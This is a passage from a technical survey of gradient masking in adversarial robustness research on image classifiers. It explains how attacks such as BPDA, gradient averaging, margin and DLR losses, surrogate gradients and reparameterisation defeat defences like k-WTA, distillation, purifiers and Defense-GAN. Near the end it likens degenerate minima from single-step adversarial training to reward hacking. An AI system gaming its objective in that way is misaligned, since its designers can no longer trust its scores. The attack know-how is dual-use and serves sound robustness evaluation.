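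$$H_\varepsilon(x) = \sum_j \sum_k \mathbf{1}\{\lvert x_j - \tau_{j,k}\rvert \le \varepsilon\}.$$

A perturbation within the budget can change at most $H_\varepsilon(x)$ bits of the code. For example, with values 0.34 and 0.74, thresholds at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and a budget of 0.07, $H_\varepsilon(x)$ is 2. If $H_\varepsilon(x)$ is zero, the input is provably safe from every perturbation within the budget.

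These classifiers have no weights or gradients. Each label has a memory of the bit patterns that occurred in its training images, and the classifier returns the label whose memory contains the most patterns from the new image. Randomly adding or subtracting 0.1 at every pixel lowered the standard version's accuracy on handwritten digits only from 94.80% to 94.71%. The same classifier did much worse against a search that used the label scores as a guide and moved one pixel at a time just across a threshold. The search succeeded on 62.0% of the first 200 test images with one threshold per pixel, and on 95.0% with six. The extra thresholds barely affected accuracy on unaltered images, which stayed between 94.5% and 95.0%.

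The position of the thresholds mattered too. A related model, BTHOWeN, places its thresholds close together around each pixel's average value, and the random noise alone cut its accuracy from 95.20% to 10.12%. When Coutinho and colleagues spaced the thresholds evenly and changed nothing else, its accuracy under the same noise was 94.33%.

### k-winners-take-all

Rounding at the input gives the attacker one bad slope to replace. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, put a discontinuity in every layer. Their activation function, k-WTA, replaces ReLU and keeps only the $k$ largest outputs of a layer:

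$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } y, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The number $k$ is a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of the layer's width, usually 0.1 or 0.2. The method was meant to make adversarial examples hard to find, not to remove them.

Suppose a layer produces 3.00, 2.01, 2.00, 0.50 and −1.00, and $k$ is 2. The two largest values pass and the rest become zero. If a small change to the image raises the third value to 2.02, the third value passes and the second becomes zero. If a unit in the next layer gives the second value a weight of 4 and the third a weight of −4, this increase of 0.02 changes the pair's contribution from 8.04 to −8.08.

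When two values swap places in k-WTA, both are generally close to some value $v$, so the next layer's input jumps by $v(W_j - W_i)$, where $W_i$ and $W_j$ are the weights attached to the old winner and the new one. A ReLU unit switches off only when its value has shrunk to zero, so $v$ is zero and the result is a kink rather than a jump. Lowering $\gamma$ makes the jumps larger because it raises the value at which k-WTA swaps winners. A swap also changes the values that the next layer ranks, so it can set off further swaps through the rest of the network.

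Xiao and colleagues supported the design with a theorem about how densely these jumps lie. It concerns one layer with $m$ inputs, $l$ outputs, random Gaussian weights and biases of zero. Multiplying every input by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking, so the theorem measures only $d(x, x')$, the part of the change that is perpendicular to $x$. If

$$l \ge \Omega\!\left(\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}\,\log\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}\right),$$

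then with probability at least $1 - 2^{-m}$, every $x'$ with $d^2(x,x')/\lVert x\rVert^2 \ge \beta$ has a different set of winners from $x$. The symbol $\Omega$ hides a constant factor. As the layer gets wider, $\beta$ can shrink, so smaller perturbations are certain to cross a discontinuity.

The condition requires a very wide layer. A CIFAR-10 image with typical pixel values near 0.5 has a Euclidean length of about 28, and the longest perturbation with a budget of 8/255 has a length of 1.74, so $\beta$ is about 0.004. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the layer needs about 120 million outputs, ignoring the constant, whereas the first layer of a standard CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 has 65,536. A cruder estimate still suggests that jumps are densely spaced in this network. If the 65,536 outputs follow a bell curve, neighbouring values near the cut-off for the top tenth are less than 0.0001 standard deviations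 apart, so almost any change to the image will swap some of them.

Xiao and colleagues explained that gradient-based training still works because it varies the weights, and the loss jumps much less often as the weights change than as the pixels do. A second theorem states that in a sufficiently wide layer, different training images have completely separate sets of winners, so training can adjust the weights for one image without disturbing another. This can only be an idealisation for the networks in the experiments, because with $\gamma = 0.1$ at most ten images can have separate winners, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Xiao and colleagues acknowledged that in practice the sets overlap and are weakly correlated. They also argued, without assuming separate sets, that the jumps nearly vanish in the training loss because it adds up the losses of many images, and a small change in the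 weights swaps winners for only a few of them. An attacker works with the loss of a single image, so the jumps aren't averaged out. Training did slow down when $\gamma$ was 0.2 or less, and they got round this by starting with a larger value and lowering it gradually.

The paper also argued that BPDA should fail because there was no known smooth function that approximates a k-WTA network. It added that even if one existed, the attacker would have to use it in every layer, and the errors would accumulate until the gradient was useless.

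### Averaging the gradient over a wide area

Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences in 2020 and included k-WTA because it masked gradients on purpose. If the defence had withstood attack, it would have contradicted the view that masking is a fundamental flaw.

Over 400 steps of PGD, ten times as many as in the original tests, the loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. A plot of the difference between the correct logit and the highest incorrect logit, along a random direction that changed the image by no more than 0.1%, showed roughly level plateaus separated by repeated abrupt jumps. Each gradient correctly described the plateau where it was computed but gave no information about the next one.

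Their answer was to estimate a slope over a region many plateaus wide. At every step they drew random perturbations $u$ from a normal distribution with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 8/255, as large as the whole budget, and combined the gradients on both sides of the current point:

$$\hat g(\delta) = \frac{2}{\sigma M}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\big[\nabla L(\delta + u_j) + \nabla L(\delta - u_j)\big], \qquad M = 20{,}000.$$

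Tramèr and colleagues had reasoned that estimating the slope from differences in the loss would work, but their published formula averages gradients instead. The two estimates agree on a continuous surface, but only the differences capture jumps in the loss. The published formula therefore relies on the regions between jumps sloping in a common direction. The attack took 100 steps and used two million gradients per image.

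| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered images | Strongest attack in the k-WTA paper | Averaged gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU, ordinary training | 92.9% | 0.0% | Not tested |
| k-WTA, ordinary training | 89.3% | 13.1% | 0% |
| ReLU, adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.6% | Not tested |
| k-WTA, adversarial training | 78.9% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

The last row is the most damaging because it shows that replacing ReLU with k-WTA removed nearly all of the robustness that the same adversarial training normally provides. The attack used in training mostly failed to find adversarial examples on the k-WTA loss surface.

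Xiao and colleagues had taken the weakness of transfer attacks as evidence against masking. Adversarial examples from another network left the ordinarily trained k-WTA model with 62.6% accuracy, far more than PGD did. But two networks can differ greatly internally, even when they have the same design, and Tramèr and colleagues noted that the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so such attacks can't refute a claim of 13% or even 50% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues didn't refute the argument about BPDA, because their attack didn't need a smooth version of k-WTA, and they left open whether one exists.

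### Binary networks

Some networks contain discontinuities that were not added as a defense against attacks. Binary networks restrict their weights to −1 and 1, and sometimes their activations to two values as well, to save memory and computing time. Binary activations make the loss jump as the pixels change, but binary weights with ordinary activations leave it continuous.

Designers have to get past the jumps themselves in order to train. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) writes out a common solution for a unit that outputs 1 if its input $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. With $C$ for the training loss and $t$ for the unit's output, the backward pass uses

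$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z} = \frac{\partial C}{\partial t}\cdot \mathbf{1}\{\lvert z\rvert \le 1\}.$$

The gradient passes through unchanged when $z$ is between −1 and 1 and is set to zero otherwise. This is the straight-through estimator with a cut-off, so an attacker who copies the training code already has a form of BPDA. It is unclear whether a substitute gradient that works well enough for training also works well enough for an attack.

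At first it seemed not to be. *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017) suspected two kinds of masking, one from unusually large logits and one from discontinuous gradients, and expected the second to be harder to overcome. Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with a budget of 8/255 and 20 restarts:

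| Network | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Binary weights | 17.91% | 38.49% |
| Binary weights and activations | 1.94% | 59.26% |

Extra PGD steps didn't help, and adversarial examples from an ordinary network worked better than PGD on the binary network itself, which suggested masking. The jumps can't be the main cause, because networks with binary weights alone have none, and adding jumps to ResNet-18 lowered its apparent robustness. Gupta and Ajanthan traced the problem to gradients that shrink almost to zero as they are backpropagated to the image. Multiplying all the logits by one well-chosen constant, which never changes the label, brought the attack's success rate close to 100% on both kinds of binary network, so the substitute gradient was already adequate.

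### Spiking networks

In a spiking network, each unit accumulates its input over several time steps in a quantity called the membrane potential. When the potential passes a threshold, the unit sends a spike, which is always worth 1, and resets. The slope of the spike with respect to the potential is zero except at the threshold, where it doesn't exist. Training replaces it with a smooth bump that the field calls a surrogate gradient (the term has nothing to do with the surrogate model in a transfer attack). A common choice, for a potential at distance $u$ from the threshold, is

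$$s(u) = \frac{\alpha}{2\left[1 + (\tfrac{\pi}{2}\alpha u)^2\right]}.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the sharpness of the bump. With $\alpha = 2$, the bump is 1 at the threshold and 0.09 at a distance of 1, while with $\alpha = 10$ these values are 5 and 0.02. A wide bump lets the gradient through even for units far from their thresholds, where a sharp bump gives almost no slope, but it follows each unit's real step less closely.

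The supplement to *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) shows one way to derive a bump-shaped surrogate gradient. It takes the difference in spike output between two membrane potentials a random distance apart, divides it by that distance, and averages the result over many random distances. The difference is zero unless the threshold lies between the two potentials, so the average is largest at the threshold and falls away on either side. This average serves as the surrogate gradient, and the range of random distances sets its width.

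An attacker can use a different surrogate gradient from the one used in training. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) compared seven surrogate gradients, leaving the forward pass unchanged, and found that the choice strongly affected how often the attack succeeded. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023) reported that one adversarially trained spiking network kept 26.51% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with gradients computed from average firing rates, but 10.06% when the attacker tried several surrogate gradients in turn and counted any success. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that reusing the training surrogate is common practice and can give a false sense of security.

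Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, stopped looking for one good bump and gave every unit its own. They measure how far the gradient has vanished at distance $u$ by $G(\alpha u)$, the share of the bump's area that lies closer to the threshold than $u$. Because $G$ is concave, its average over many distances is at most its value at the average distance:

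$$\mathbb{E}\big[G(\alpha \lvert u\rvert)\big] \le G\big(\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\lvert u\rvert\big) \le A \quad\text{if}\quad \alpha \le \frac{G^{-1}(A)}{\mathbb{E}\lvert u\rvert}.$$

The attack tracks each unit's average distance from its threshold as the image changes, and makes that unit's bump as sharp as the limit $A$ allows. Units that stay near their thresholds get sharp bumps, and the rest get wide ones. Even with these gradients, ordinary PGD had not converged after hundreds of steps, so the researchers also designed a version that adapts its step size for each pixel.

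Wang and colleagues tested the combination on spiking networks trained with several forms of adversarial training, and it succeeded substantially more often than earlier attacks. In the version published in 2026, they conclude that the field has significantly overestimated the robustness of current spiking networks.

That makes it harder to interpret defences that work by making the gradient sparse. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) found that one family of undefended spiking networks was about as robust as several purpose-built defences, and linked this to the small share of pixels with a non-zero gradient. The study checked the size of the gradients to rule out masking. However, all of these gradients passed through a surrogate, so their sparsity partly reflects the choice of surrogate.

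Wang et al., in *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, train the membrane potentials to stay away from the firing thresholds, which makes the gradients even sparser. An attacker should then have to move a potential further to change a spike, and should also have less slope to follow when using a surrogate derivative of fixed width. An attack that widens the surrogate derivative as the potentials move away from the thresholds would help to separate the real gain in robustness from gradient masking.

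### Compression before classification

Modern compression models raise the same problem on a larger scale. A neural network compresses the image into a short code and reconstructs it, and the classifier sees only the reconstruction, in the hope that this removes the perturbation. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the resulting robustness survives a determined attacker. They paid particular attention to realism, meaning how closely the reconstructions as a group resemble natural photographs. A realistic model replaces lost detail with plausible invented detail, such as the texture of leaves.

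The attacks on ImageNet classifiers used budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. The attacker could choose between the gradient computed through the compression model, BPDA with the identity, and BPDA with a separate network trained to imitate the compression model. For JPEG, the first option used a smooth version of the rounding. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 after 10 steps of PGD at 8/255.

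| Compression | Unaltered images | Gradient through the model | BPDA, identity | BPDA, trained imitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 78.72% | 3.18% | 0.02% |
| JPEG | 70.30% | 5.19% | 10.01% | 0.24% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 8.60% | 33.58% | 12.12% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 23.92% | 50.77% | 26.64% |

Hyperprior is a clear case of gradient masking. Attacks using its own gradient had no effect on accuracy, and at 400 steps a random vector did just as well (78.74% against 79.18%). Replacing the gradient with a stand-in then brought accuracy to almost zero. With CRDR, which has an adjustable level of realism, the model's own gradient gave a stronger attack than the identity, presumably because the reconstruction differs too much from the original image for the identity to be a good stand-in. An evaluation using only the identity would have put the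 high-realism version's robustness at more than twice the measured value.

Ten steps were also too few. In a test on 5,000 images at 8/255, the accuracy of high-realism CRDR fell from 24.36% with 10 steps to 8.86% with 100 and 6.46% with 400. The low-realism version fell from 8.56% to 1.52%. Much of the robustness in the table therefore came from stopping the attack early, but a gap between the two versions remained. At 4/255 and 400 steps, the high-realism version kept 19.22% accuracy and the low-realism version 7.68%. The gap is partly due to the high-realism version being more accurate to begin with, but that version also kept a larger share of its original accuracy (31% against 17%).

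Räber and colleagues plotted the loss around attacked images and measured its standard deviation to check whether realism merely roughened the loss surface. The standard deviation was 0.054 for the bare classifier, 0.334 with low-realism compression and 0.316 with high-realism compression. Both types of compression made the surface more variable and showed some gradient masking, but realism didn't add to it. The researchers concluded that realism itself makes the classifier harder to attack.

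The standard deviation is a crude measure for this purpose, because a steep, smooth slope also produces a large value, while a fine ripple that ruins the gradient produces almost none. The comparison across step counts is better evidence, although accuracy was still falling at 400 steps, so the true gap could be smaller. Räber and colleagues placed high-realism CRDR in front of eleven classifiers that were already robust, and the accuracy of all eleven fell.

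## Flat regions from saturated outputs, finite precision and long computations

An attacker can compute a gradient of exactly zero even when the loss surface slopes everywhere, because computers store numbers with limited precision and round very small ones to zero. The gradient can become that small if the classifier is extremely confident, or if the gradient shrinks as it is propagated back to the pixels through a long computation.

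### How confidence shrinks the gradient

In terms of the logits, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

To find its slope with respect to one logit $z_i$, take the two terms in turn. The first contributes −1 if $i$ is the correct label and 0 otherwise. The second contributes $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is the probability $p_i$. So

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \mathbf{1}[i = y].$$

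Each slope is the label's probability minus its target, which is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the rest. The chain rule carries these slopes back to the pixels. Since $1 - p_y$ equals the sum of the other probabilities, the result can be written as

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \, \nabla_x (z_i - z_y).$$

The loss gradient is a sum over the wrong labels. Each term is the gradient of the wrong label's logit minus the correct label's logit, weighted by the wrong label's probability. As the classifier becomes more confident in the correct label, these weights shrink towards zero, although the logit differences can still change just as steeply with the input.

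With logits of 3, 1 and 0, where the first label is correct, the slopes of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits are −0.156, 0.114 and 0.042. Multiplying the logits by ten leaves the predicted label unchanged but shrinks the largest slope to about 0.000000002. PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's slope, so it can still use a tiny gradient until rounding turns it into zero.

### Two thresholds in 32-bit arithmetic

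Most networks compute with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have a sign, an exponent and a 23-bit fraction. Software usually subtracts the largest logit from all of them before applying the softmax. If the correct logit leads its only serious rival by $\Delta$, then

$$p_y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad p_{\text{rival}} = \frac{e^{-\Delta}}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}.$$

The 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 1 are $2^{-23}$ apart, so $1 + e^{-\Delta}$ rounds to exactly 1 once $e^{-\Delta}$ is no more than $2^{-24}$. This happens when the lead $\Delta$ reaches $24 \log 2$, or about 17. The computed loss is then 0, and so is its slope with respect to the correct logit.

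The rival class's term in the gradient remains nonzero because floating-point numbers are much denser near 0 than near 1, but the correct class's term is lost. The attacker therefore gets $p_i \nabla z_i$ instead of $p_i \nabla (z_i - z_y)$. Following this gradient raises the rival's logit even where the correct logit rises faster, so the gradient can point the wrong way well before it vanishes.

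The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is $2^{-149}$, and anything up to half of that rounds to zero. The rival's probability therefore underflows at a lead of $150 \log 2$, or about 104. Numbers below $2^{-126}$, called subnormal, have fewer accurate digits, and some systems replace them with zero to save time. This lowers the threshold to $126 \log 2$, or about 87. The gradient can also underflow later, when backpropagation multiplies it by small weights. In 16-bit arithmetic, the correct probability rounds to 1 at a lead of about 8, and the rival's underflows at about 17.

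### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation produced leads of this size as a side effect of training. It uses a softmax that divides the logits by a temperature $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The defender trains a network at a high temperature, records its probabilities for the training images, and trains a second network of the same size on those probabilities at the same temperature. The defender then sets the temperature back to 1 to classify new images. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) explains that this makes the predictions more confident.

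During training at $T = 100$, the loss depends only on the logits divided by 100, so the network learns logits roughly 100 times as large. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the absolute values of the logits summed to an average of 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one. At a temperature of 1, most of the wrong labels' probabilities round to zero and the gradient vanishes.

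The original tests used an attack that picks pixels by their gradients and sets them fully on or off until the classifier returns a chosen wrong label. On handwritten digits, the attack's success rate fell from 91% at $T = 1$ to 24% at $T = 5$ and about 0.5% at $T = 100$.

Carlini and Wagner restored the gradient by dividing the distilled network's logits by 100 before the softmax. They also made two small changes to how the attack picked pixels. It then succeeded on 96.4% of the digits, changing 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network it succeeded on 86% and changed 45. They cautioned that this comparison isn't entirely fair, because they had adjusted the attack to suit distilled networks.

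Computing the gradient from the logits doesn't always help. One version of the pixel attack did this, but it too failed on distilled networks because it treated changes in all logits as equally important. Raising a very unlikely label's logit from −100 to −90 has almost no effect on the prediction, yet it could stop the attack from choosing a useful pixel. Distillation made these irrelevant changes about 100 times larger. The attacker needs a loss based on the logits that determine the predicted label.

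### Losses that do not saturate

The margin loss is the strongest wrong logit minus the correct one:

$$M = \max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y .$$

The difference between the largest incorrect logit and the correct logit is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Its derivative is 1 with respect to the largest incorrect logit and −1 with respect to the correct logit, no matter how confident the classifier is.

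A month after their first attack on distillation, the same two researchers compared seven loss functions in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). They chose a targeted version of the margin loss, which steers the classifier towards a wrong label that the attacker picks. Their attack minimizes this loss together with the size of the perturbation. It succeeded against distilled digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers on every image they tried, under three measures of perturbation size.

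Distillation made the perturbations somewhat larger. For an average choice of target label, their Euclidean length rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. But 0.60 is only about a third of the length of a perturbation that changes every CIFAR-10 value by 8/255.

A targeted attack can also avoid saturation by lowering the cross-entropy $-\log p_t$ for a wrong label $t$. The slope with respect to the logit $z_t$ is $p_t - 1$, which is close to −1 when the classifier is confident in the correct label. This gradient disappears only if the software computes $p_t$, rounds it to zero and then takes the logarithm. Combining the softmax and the logarithm in one formula avoids the problem. An untargeted attack cannot avoid saturation this way, because the loss it tries to raise is nearly flat even in exact arithmetic.

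Saturation doesn't fully explain why FGSM fails on distilled networks. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that FGSM still failed after the attacker divided the logits by the temperature, and its authors could not explain why.

Rescaling the logits also changes the margin loss, though less harmfully. If a designer multiplies all the logits by 100, the margin loss and its gradient grow by the same factor. The signs that PGD uses stay the same, but an attack that uses the gradient's size will take different steps, and an extreme factor could still cause numerical trouble. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, removed the dependence on scale with the difference of logits ratio, or DLR loss:

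$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}} .$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by a constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the ratio stays the same. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither the numerator nor the denominator. The table gives the three losses for one set of logits at three scales.

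| Logits (first label correct) | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03, 0.01, 0 | 1.08 | −0.02 | −0.67 |
| 3, 1, 0 | 0.17 | −2 | −0.67 |
| 300, 100, 0 | 0 in 32-bit arithmetic | −200 | −0.67 |

Croce and Hein showed the effect of logit scale on a published CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% accuracy on unaltered images. With cross-entropy, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Every version of PGD they tried left accuracy at exactly 78.94%, whatever the step size, a sign that the attacks weren't moving. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD much more effective, and the full AutoAttack ensemble cut accuracy to 40.22%.

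They also compared the losses on 43 networks trained to be robust, using Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that begins with large steps and halves them when progress stalls. Average accuracy under attack was 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the margin loss and 48.5% with DLR. On individual networks, the margin loss was at most 5 percentage points better than DLR and up to 21 points worse. Scale is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the denominator in DLR also changes the gradient's direction, favouring points where the top two logits are close together and well above the third.

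DLR still relies on the network's gradients, so it can fail on a discontinuous classifier such as k-WTA. It also needs at least three labels.

### Ballots and two-label classifiers

Gradients can also vanish in ordinary classifiers if the task is easy enough. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained six models without defences to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. One training set contained 42,679 images of clearly blank or filled bubbles, and a larger set added 423,703 artificial borderline marks.

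The researchers chose 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles that each model classified correctly, and checked the gradient at every PGD step. ResNet-20, a 20-layer residual network, trained on the clear bubbles, had a gradient of exactly zero at the first step for all 1,000 images. A small convolutional network had a zero gradient at that step for all 500 filled bubbles and none of the blank ones. A linear classifier had no zero gradients on these images.

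Mahmood and colleagues traced one zero gradient by hand. ResNet-20 gave a borderline mark logits of 49.218 and −48.582, a lead of 97.8. The wrong label's probability was therefore about $3 \times 10^{-43}$, which the calculation rounded to zero. Because the lead is between the thresholds of 87 and 104, 32-bit arithmetic can represent this probability as a subnormal number, so the software or hardware probably flushed it to zero. A similar-looking mark with a lead of 36.6 had a non-zero gradient.

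DLR isn't defined for two labels, so the experiment used only its numerator, the margin loss. The table gives ResNet-20's accuracy under Auto-PGD with each loss.

| Training set | Loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear bubbles | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear bubbles | Margin | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |
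| With borderline marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| With borderline marks | Margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the image with any other, so a working attack should reduce accuracy to 0%. With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD left accuracy at 64.4% on the network trained with borderline marks and 100% on the other. Ordinary PGD and a version with momentum did better on the first network, but still left about 16% at every budget, including 255/255. The margin loss reduced accuracy to 0% on both networks at that budget.

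Accuracy under the cross-entropy attack also rose as the perturbation budget grew, possibly because Auto-PGD's first steps are twice as large as the budget and can land where the output is saturated again.

On the network trained with clear bubbles, however, the margin loss found no adversarial examples at 8/255 either, so that network's resistance to small perturbations may be real. But it classified only 78.56% of the combined validation images correctly, because it had never learned to handle borderline marks, which real elections produce.

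The study considered a dishonest printer who prints blank bubbles that the classifier reads as filled. At 16/255, attacks using the margin loss made all six models trained with borderline marks misread every blank test bubble. After printing and scanning, the linear classifier still misread all 500 blank bubbles, but ResNet-20 misread only 3.8%, and two other convolutional networks misread none. The attacks didn't account for printing noise, so an adaptive attack might do better.

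Mahmood and colleagues believed they were the first to observe gradient masking in classifiers without a defence. The binary networks that Gupta and Ajanthan attacked in 2020 are arguably an earlier case, since those networks weren't a defence either.

### Purifiers and long computations

Some defences clean up the image before classifying it. A purifier typically uses a generative model, trained to produce realistic images, to find a realistic image close to the input. The search takes many steps, and the classifier sees only its result. If step $k$ has the slope matrix $J_k$, the gradient with respect to the original pixels is

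$$J_1^\top J_2^\top \cdots J_N^\top \, \nabla F ,$$

where $\nabla F$ is the classifier's gradient with respect to the purified image. If every step shrinks the gradient by 10%, about 0.003% of it remains after 100 steps. If every step enlarges it by 10%, it grows nearly 14,000-fold. A gradient that starts at 1 and halves at every step rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic after 150 steps. Rescaling the logits or choosing a better loss changes only $\nabla F$, so it does not repair the rest of the product.

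PixelDefend, one of the ICLR 2018 defences, uses PixelCNN, a model that assigns probabilities to images. PixelDefend searches greedily for the most probable image within the perturbation budget of the input. Its developers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. They dismissed attacks on the whole system as impractical, saying that the gradients vanish and take a lot of computation.

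Athalye and colleagues avoided both problems with BPDA, which cut accuracy to 9%. The attack failed completely when they also used a stand-in for the purifier in the forward pass, so the attacker still has to run the real one. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone. Their version of PixelDefend used a later model, PixelCNN++, because a trained copy was available.

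### Reparameterisation and Defense-GAN

Defense-GAN replaces the input with the closest image that a generator can produce. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a picture of a digit, and the defence classifies $G(z^*)$, where

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \lVert G(z) - x \rVert .$$

It finds $z^*$ by running gradient descent from several random starting points. Its designers attacked it by computing gradients through all the descent steps. Even with no limit on perturbation size, they fooled the most vulnerable version on only 30% of images and the strongest on less than 5%. Athalye and colleagues took this as a sign that the gradients were broken.

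Reparameterisation gets round the loop by searching over a different set of variables. Suppose that $g$ is the purifier and $f$ is the classifier, and that the attacker can find a differentiable function $h$ for which $g(h(z)) = h(z)$. The purifier then leaves every image of the form $h(z)$ unchanged, so

$$f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)).$$

The attacker can search over $z$ and compute gradients through $f$ and $h$ alone. For an ideal Defense-GAN, $h$ is the generator, because the closest image that the generator can produce to $G(z)$ is $G(z)$ itself. The attack minimizes

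$$\lVert G(z) - x \rVert_2^2 + c\,\ell(G(z)),$$

where $\ell$ is small when the classifier is wrong and $c$ sets the balance between fooling the classifier and staying close to the original image. The gradient passes through the generator only once.

This attack found an adversarial example for every image it was run on. The average perturbation was about 1.46 times as large as that needed to fool an undefended classifier. The generator can therefore produce adversarial examples, which undermines the idea behind the defence.

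But the attack failed against the real Defense-GAN because the defence's gradient descent doesn't find the closest image exactly, so $g(G(z))$ differs slightly from $G(z)$. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA on the actual purifier and succeeded 45% of the time, leaving 55% accuracy. It was the only defence in their study that they defeated only partially. The remaining accuracy came from errors in the projection, so a better projection would have made the defence easier to attack.

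### Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images a little at a time, can also serve as purifiers. The purifier adds enough random noise to drown out the perturbation, then runs the denoising network repeatedly until the image is clean. The gradient again has to pass through every step. It also varies with the random noise, so the attacker needs to average it over several runs.

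Ordinary backpropagation stores the network's internal values at every step, so 100 steps need about 100 times the memory of one. An attacker can save memory by computing the gradient through only some of the steps, or by solving an equation that approximately reconstructs the intermediate images in reverse order. Both methods introduce errors, which can make the purifier look more robust than it is.

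The attacker can avoid those errors by storing only the image and the noise at each step and recomputing the internal values when needed. This gives the same gradient as ordinary backpropagation, apart from rounding, and requires roughly one extra forward pass. The recomputation has to reuse the same noise, because new noise would give the gradient of a different run. Even an exact gradient can vanish or explode over many steps, so a failed attack would not show that the purifier is robust.

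The time these attacks take does not measure a defence's security. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds than if it takes one.

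## Misleading surfaces learned in training

A network's loss surface can mislead an attacker even when every part of the network is differentiable and every gradient is correct and large enough not to round to zero. Training can produce such a surface unintentionally. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the images that an attack produces, and that loss can fall either because the network becomes robust or because its loss surface leads the attack to harmless images.

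### Two ways to satisfy a single-step attack

Training against PGD is slow, so many researchers have trained against FGSM or a similar attack that takes one step. The training problem then becomes

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x + \delta_1(\theta), y)\big], \qquad \delta_1(\theta) = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The weights $\theta$ appear twice. They determine how the network classifies the perturbed image, and they also determine which perturbation the attack computes. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr and colleagues argued that a flexible enough network can therefore reach the minimum in two very different ways. One is to have a low loss everywhere in the box. The other is to have a surface on which

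$$L(\delta_1) \ll \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\delta),$$

so the single step lands on a harmless image while adversarial examples remain elsewhere in the box. They called the second solution a degenerate minimum. The training loss is equally low in both cases, so it gives no warning. They compared it to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way that its designer did not intend.

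For example, suppose that the loss along the FGSM step is $12u(1-u)$, where $u$ is the fraction of the step taken, from 0 at the original image to 1 at the full budget. The slope at the original image is 12, so the attacker expects a loss of 12 at the end of the step. The actual loss there is 0, so training on that image does not correct the classifier. Halfway along, the loss is 3, which is above $\log 10 \approx 2.30$, so a classifier with ten labels must be wrong at that point. PGD with steps of a quarter of the budget reaches this point in two steps.

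### Evidence from ImageNet classifiers

Kurakin and colleagues had trained Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, against a single-step attack that pushes each image towards the label the network finds least likely. Tramèr and colleagues compared this network with an ordinary Inception v3. A single step reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found on the ordinary network, but 7% on the adversarially trained one. The cosine similarity between the single-step and iterative perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average length of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the surface had not gone flat.

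They also measured error rates with a budget of 16/256:

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
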